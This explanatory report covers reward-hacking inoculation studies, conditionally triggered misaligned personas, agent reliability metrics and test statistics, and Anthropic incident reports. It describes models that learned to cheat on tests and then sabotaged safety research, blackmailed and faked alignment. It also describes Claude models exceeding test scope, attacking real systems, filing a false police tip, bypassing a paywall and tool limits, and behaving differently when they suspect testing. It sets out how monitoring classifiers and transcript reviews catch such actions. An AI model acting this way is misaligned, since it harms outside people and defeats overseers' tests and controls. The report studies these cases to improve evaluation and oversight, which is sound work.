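Both of these papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies given answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover how to earn reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that tested inoculation in this setting. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the system prompt presented cheating as acceptable during training, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

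Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that a correct solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They measured how often the trained models behaved badly in other situations, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without inoculation were clearly more misaligned than models that had not learned to cheat. Inoculated models also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of the models that had not.

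The result may depend on the model or the environment. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

Another experiment introduced the same idea before reinforcement learning, so that the training prompts would not have to change. The model was first trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, it described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

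In another test, documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences did make the models that later cheated reason in that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and their documents were a tiny amount of text compared with the model's earlier training data. Still, the model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor predictor of what it would learn from cheating.

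### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model is always trained with the same instruction, so it too could learn to ignore that instruction and misbehave whatever it is told. Inoculation relies on the model learning to misbehave only when asked, which is closer to what it already does. But training does not determine which other instructions the model will treat as requests to misbehave.

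Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that quite innocent instructions can trigger bad behaviour a model learned in training. They used a set of training examples that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when questions have a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in this format. They then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction, but did so almost every time when given the training instruction. Some also did so often when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

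An inoculation instruction that asked for the kind of answer a well-known person from the 20th century might have given was much safer, because the persona then returned only with very similar instructions. In tests with insecure code, however, models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers when simply told to be honest and direct. Telling the original model to be honest and direct had no such effect.

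These models learned from fixed examples, many of them written by another model. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, which may be safer because the model was already more likely to produce them. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely when instructed to. When another model had written the false answers, repeating the training instruction later led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and instructions with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. But with Qwen3-32B, using the model's own answers did not substantially reduce misalignment.

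## How far can test results be relied on once an agent is deployed?

Tests cover few of the situations an agent will meet, so anyone deploying it has to judge how much the results show about the rest. For example, an inoculated model that takes on a harmful persona only when asked to be funny will pass every test that leaves out this instruction. Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which omits much of what a deployer needs to know.

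### What an average success rate hides

Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of trials. One is erratic, with an independent 90% chance of success in every trial. The other is patchy, always succeeding in nine environments out of ten and always failing in the tenth.

Each user runs the agent eight times in one environment. The erratic agent succeeds all eight times with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so most of its users see at least one failure. With the patchy agent, 90% of users see no failures, and the other 10% see it fail all eight times.

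Which agent is better depends on the purpose. If failures are obvious and harmless, the erratic agent's users can try again, and two attempts are enough 99% of the time. Trying again doesn't help users in environments where the patchy agent fails, but a deployer who can identify those environments can keep the agent out of them.

Repeated runs distinguish the two agents. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share in which all k succeed. With eight attempts, the erratic agent scores almost 100% on pass@k and 43% on pass^k, while the patchy agent scores 90% on both.

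### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, involve similar actions and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is how well the success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
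- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The patchy agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. Estimating p from only a few runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With the five runs per task that they used, the erratic agent would average 0.71, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

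They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Wherever possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling that language models normally use to choose words.

The models still often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another. Over the 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but carry them out in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

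Most models handled failed tools and altered data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The changes to the tools were fairly mild, so these results don't contradict the drop in performance that Gu and colleagues found when they gave actions meaningless names.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits serious violations in 1%. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement.

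Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On these, the agents' confidence matched their results more closely, because correct, confident answers no longer counted as errors. The study is limited because it used one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations.

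### The number of test environments

Suppose an agent has no failures in 50 test environments, drawn independently from the environments it will meet in deployment. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is about 5.8%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5.8%, but the test cannot rule out a rate of, say, 4%. For n environments without a failure, the limit is

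1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Test environments, all without failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 50 environments raises the limit from 5.8% to 9.1%.

Running the agent ten times in each of the 50 environments produces 500 results, but they are not independent, so the 0.6% limit for 500 independent results does not apply. Suppose that in 5% of buildings, the wrong door locks behind the robot. The chance that a sample of 50 buildings includes none with this fault is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, whether the robot visits each building once or ten times.

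Repeated runs still help find failures that happen only some of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had this chance of going wrong, a tester who did only five runs would have missed the problem 31% of the time.

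Test environments also have to be independent of each other. The 26 tasks from τ-bench all take place at the same simulated airline, so they count as one environment for judging whether an agent would work at other airlines.

The limit no longer applies if the agent is deployed in a different kind of environment from those it was tested in. A robot that has left 299 office buildings without a failure may still fail in most hospitals, and testing it in more offices would not reveal this. Language-model agents trained in one environment often improved a lot there but hardly at all in others, so good results in familiar environments are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

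### A test plan

Earlier experiments suggest several tests that a developer could combine. The developer should choose the passing scores before seeing any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends reporting each measure separately, so that a high score on one cannot hide a low score on another.

Developers can test how well an agent generalises by holding out whole families of environments. For example, a company that can simulate offices, hospitals, warehouses, schools, shops and stations could train its robot in five of these families, test it in the sixth, and repeat this until it has held out each family once. If a robot trained in offices but not hospitals succeeds in new offices and fails in hospitals, its skills work only in certain families.

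Success in all six would be encouraging, but only weak evidence about a seventh. Even if the six were a random sample of all the families the robot might meet, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in at most 39% of families. This test also requires six training runs. A company that buys access to a language model cannot control the model's original training, so it would have to build new environments instead, perhaps with invented facts like those that Kabra and colleagues used.

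The tester changes only the summary, running the agent in the same environment with a true summary, no summary, a summary of another environment, and a summary that contains one false statement. The two-door example, in which the exit is door A in 70% of buildings, shows what to look for. The table gives the average number of tries that three different robots need.

| Robot | True summary | No summary | False summary |
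|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the summary but remembers failed tries | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Obeys the summary and has no memory | 1 | 1.9 | Never gets out |
| Reads the summary and remembers failed tries | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |

With only a true summary, the last two robots would look equally good. The false summary shows which of them can recover.

If removing the summary doesn't change the agent's performance, the agent may be ignoring it or may be able to get the same information elsewhere. Testing the agent in environments that look the same but require different actions can show which. If a summary of another environment works as well as the true one, and both work better than none, the agent benefits from having some text in its prompt but isn't using what the text describes.

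An agent given the summary of a different environment will usually make many observations that conflict with it. A single false statement in an otherwise correct summary may conflict with only one observation, so an agent that copes with the wrong summary can still fail on the false statement. Small models often did worse with false search results than with none, so a developer should not assume that an agent will notice either kind of error.

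An agent's skill and its goal should be scored separately. This requires environments where the intended goal and its likely stand-ins are in different places, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level. Suppose one agent gets the coin in 45 of 200 such levels and runs to the end without it in another 135. A second agent also gets the coin in 45 levels but dies or gets stuck in the other 155. Both have a success rate of 22.5%, but the first agent reaches the coin or the end in 90% of levels and takes the coin in only a quarter of these. More practice in the same levels might help the second agent, while the first needs different levels.

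The tester should record what the agent does when the summary conflicts with what it observes. The agent may carry on without noticing, mention the conflict and carry on, ask someone, or stop. The tester should also count how often it asks or stops when the summary is true, because otherwise an agent that always asks for help would get a perfect score.

An agent may notice a problem and still not act on it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that were in effect accidental tests of an agent given a false summary of its environment. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. While attempting its exercises, it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

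In some cases, the models tried to stop. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. A test that recorded only whether the agent noticed the mismatch would have counted this as a success. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how often models do this elsewhere.

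### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
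- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the model's tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. The report does not name the organisations, and it gives less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

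ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the report on the instructions given to Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited purchases, logging in, opening accounts and entering personal data. They also told the model not to "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms.

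On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and filled in its tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

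A false tip to the police could count as destructive, but the instructions left the model to decide this. Adding form submission to the list of forbidden actions would prevent this mistake, though no list can anticipate everything an agent might do on the web. Listing the permitted actions instead, such as reading pages and following links, would be safer, but it would prevent the agent from doing legitimate tasks that require other actions.

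Anthropic later confirmed a case that Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) recounts from reporting by Axios and *The Guardian*. Anthropic staff were using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. Without being asked, Claude requested an access token from a Georgia state website and retrieved total vote counts that the state normally charges for. It did not access individual voters' records. Anthropic said it had since introduced measures to block such actions.

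Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that after the October report, Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests and added a new blocker. This protects real websites from the tests, but a test without the live web is less like deployment, so it gives weaker evidence of how an agent would treat a real site.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not carry over to deployment. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not reporting full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

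### Limiting use to tested conditions

A deployer can reduce the difference between tests and deployment by using the agent only in the kinds of environment where it has passed. For example, a robot tested in offices with loads of up to 5 kg would not carry heavier loads or work in hospitals. This makes the statistical limit from testing relevant again, provided the test offices resemble the ones where the robot will work.

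Tests go out of date as companies move their databases and change their tools, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time. They also suggest requiring minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent leaves a restricted trial, with stricter requirements if nobody will review its work. An agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who checks its code, but unacceptable for unattended customer service.

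### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The tested conditions are often hard to list in advance, so a deployer may want software that recognises unfamiliar ones. For instance, an agent with a world model could compare its predictions with what happens and stop when they differ too much.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar environments are rare. Suppose that 10 jobs in 1,000 involve an unfamiliar environment, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the others. It raises about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are correct. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar environments.

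Some dangers look familiar until it is too late to avoid them. A robot's predictions may be accurate until its foot touches ice. A CoinRun level with the coin moved looks much like any other level, and an agent running past the coin would still predict its own movements correctly.

The agent's own confidence might be another warning sign, but only if it is lower on tasks the agent is likely to fail. An agent that succeeds in 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They also found that confidence had generally become better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. They asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished, which is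 too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

### Handing over to a person

Handing over to a person every time an agent makes a mistake would waste a lot of time. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents working on websites, documents and spreadsheets. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was about 55% in one collection of browser and desktop tasks and 33% in another that contained only web tasks, but the two collections used different models.

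In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no clear sign of having noticed its error. A deployer who intervened only when the agent seemed not to have noticed a mistake would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to recover.

Duan and colleagues built a program, ReCoF, that uses an agent's last few steps to predict whether the agent will recover from an error. It scored 9% higher on average than the best existing method on a standard measure of prediction quality. Such predictions could save time where mistakes are easy to undo. But "recovery" here means only that the agent gets past the error and can continue its task, even if the harm remains. Waiting to see whether the agent recovered would not have stopped the false tip from reaching the police.

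The harm that people prevent also has to justify the time they spend. Song and colleagues point out that automation saves less work when people have to take over failed tasks. If asking a person costs $5 and a failure costs $1,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5%, assuming that the person would prevent the failure. To be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 0.5%, a developer would need to test the agent in 598 independent environments with no failures. Passing in 50 would not be enough to show that the agent is safe to work alone, even if it is.

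### Blocking actions and checking records

A program outside the agent can also stop dangerous actions, even if the agent would not stop itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can only stop actions it recognises, and every false alarm ends a legitimate task.

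Anthropic also checks records of what its models have done, which takes a lot of computing. After the four cybersecurity incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

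Checking records can reveal a problem before it happens again, but it cannot stop it from happening the first time. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 72 days after Claude sent it.
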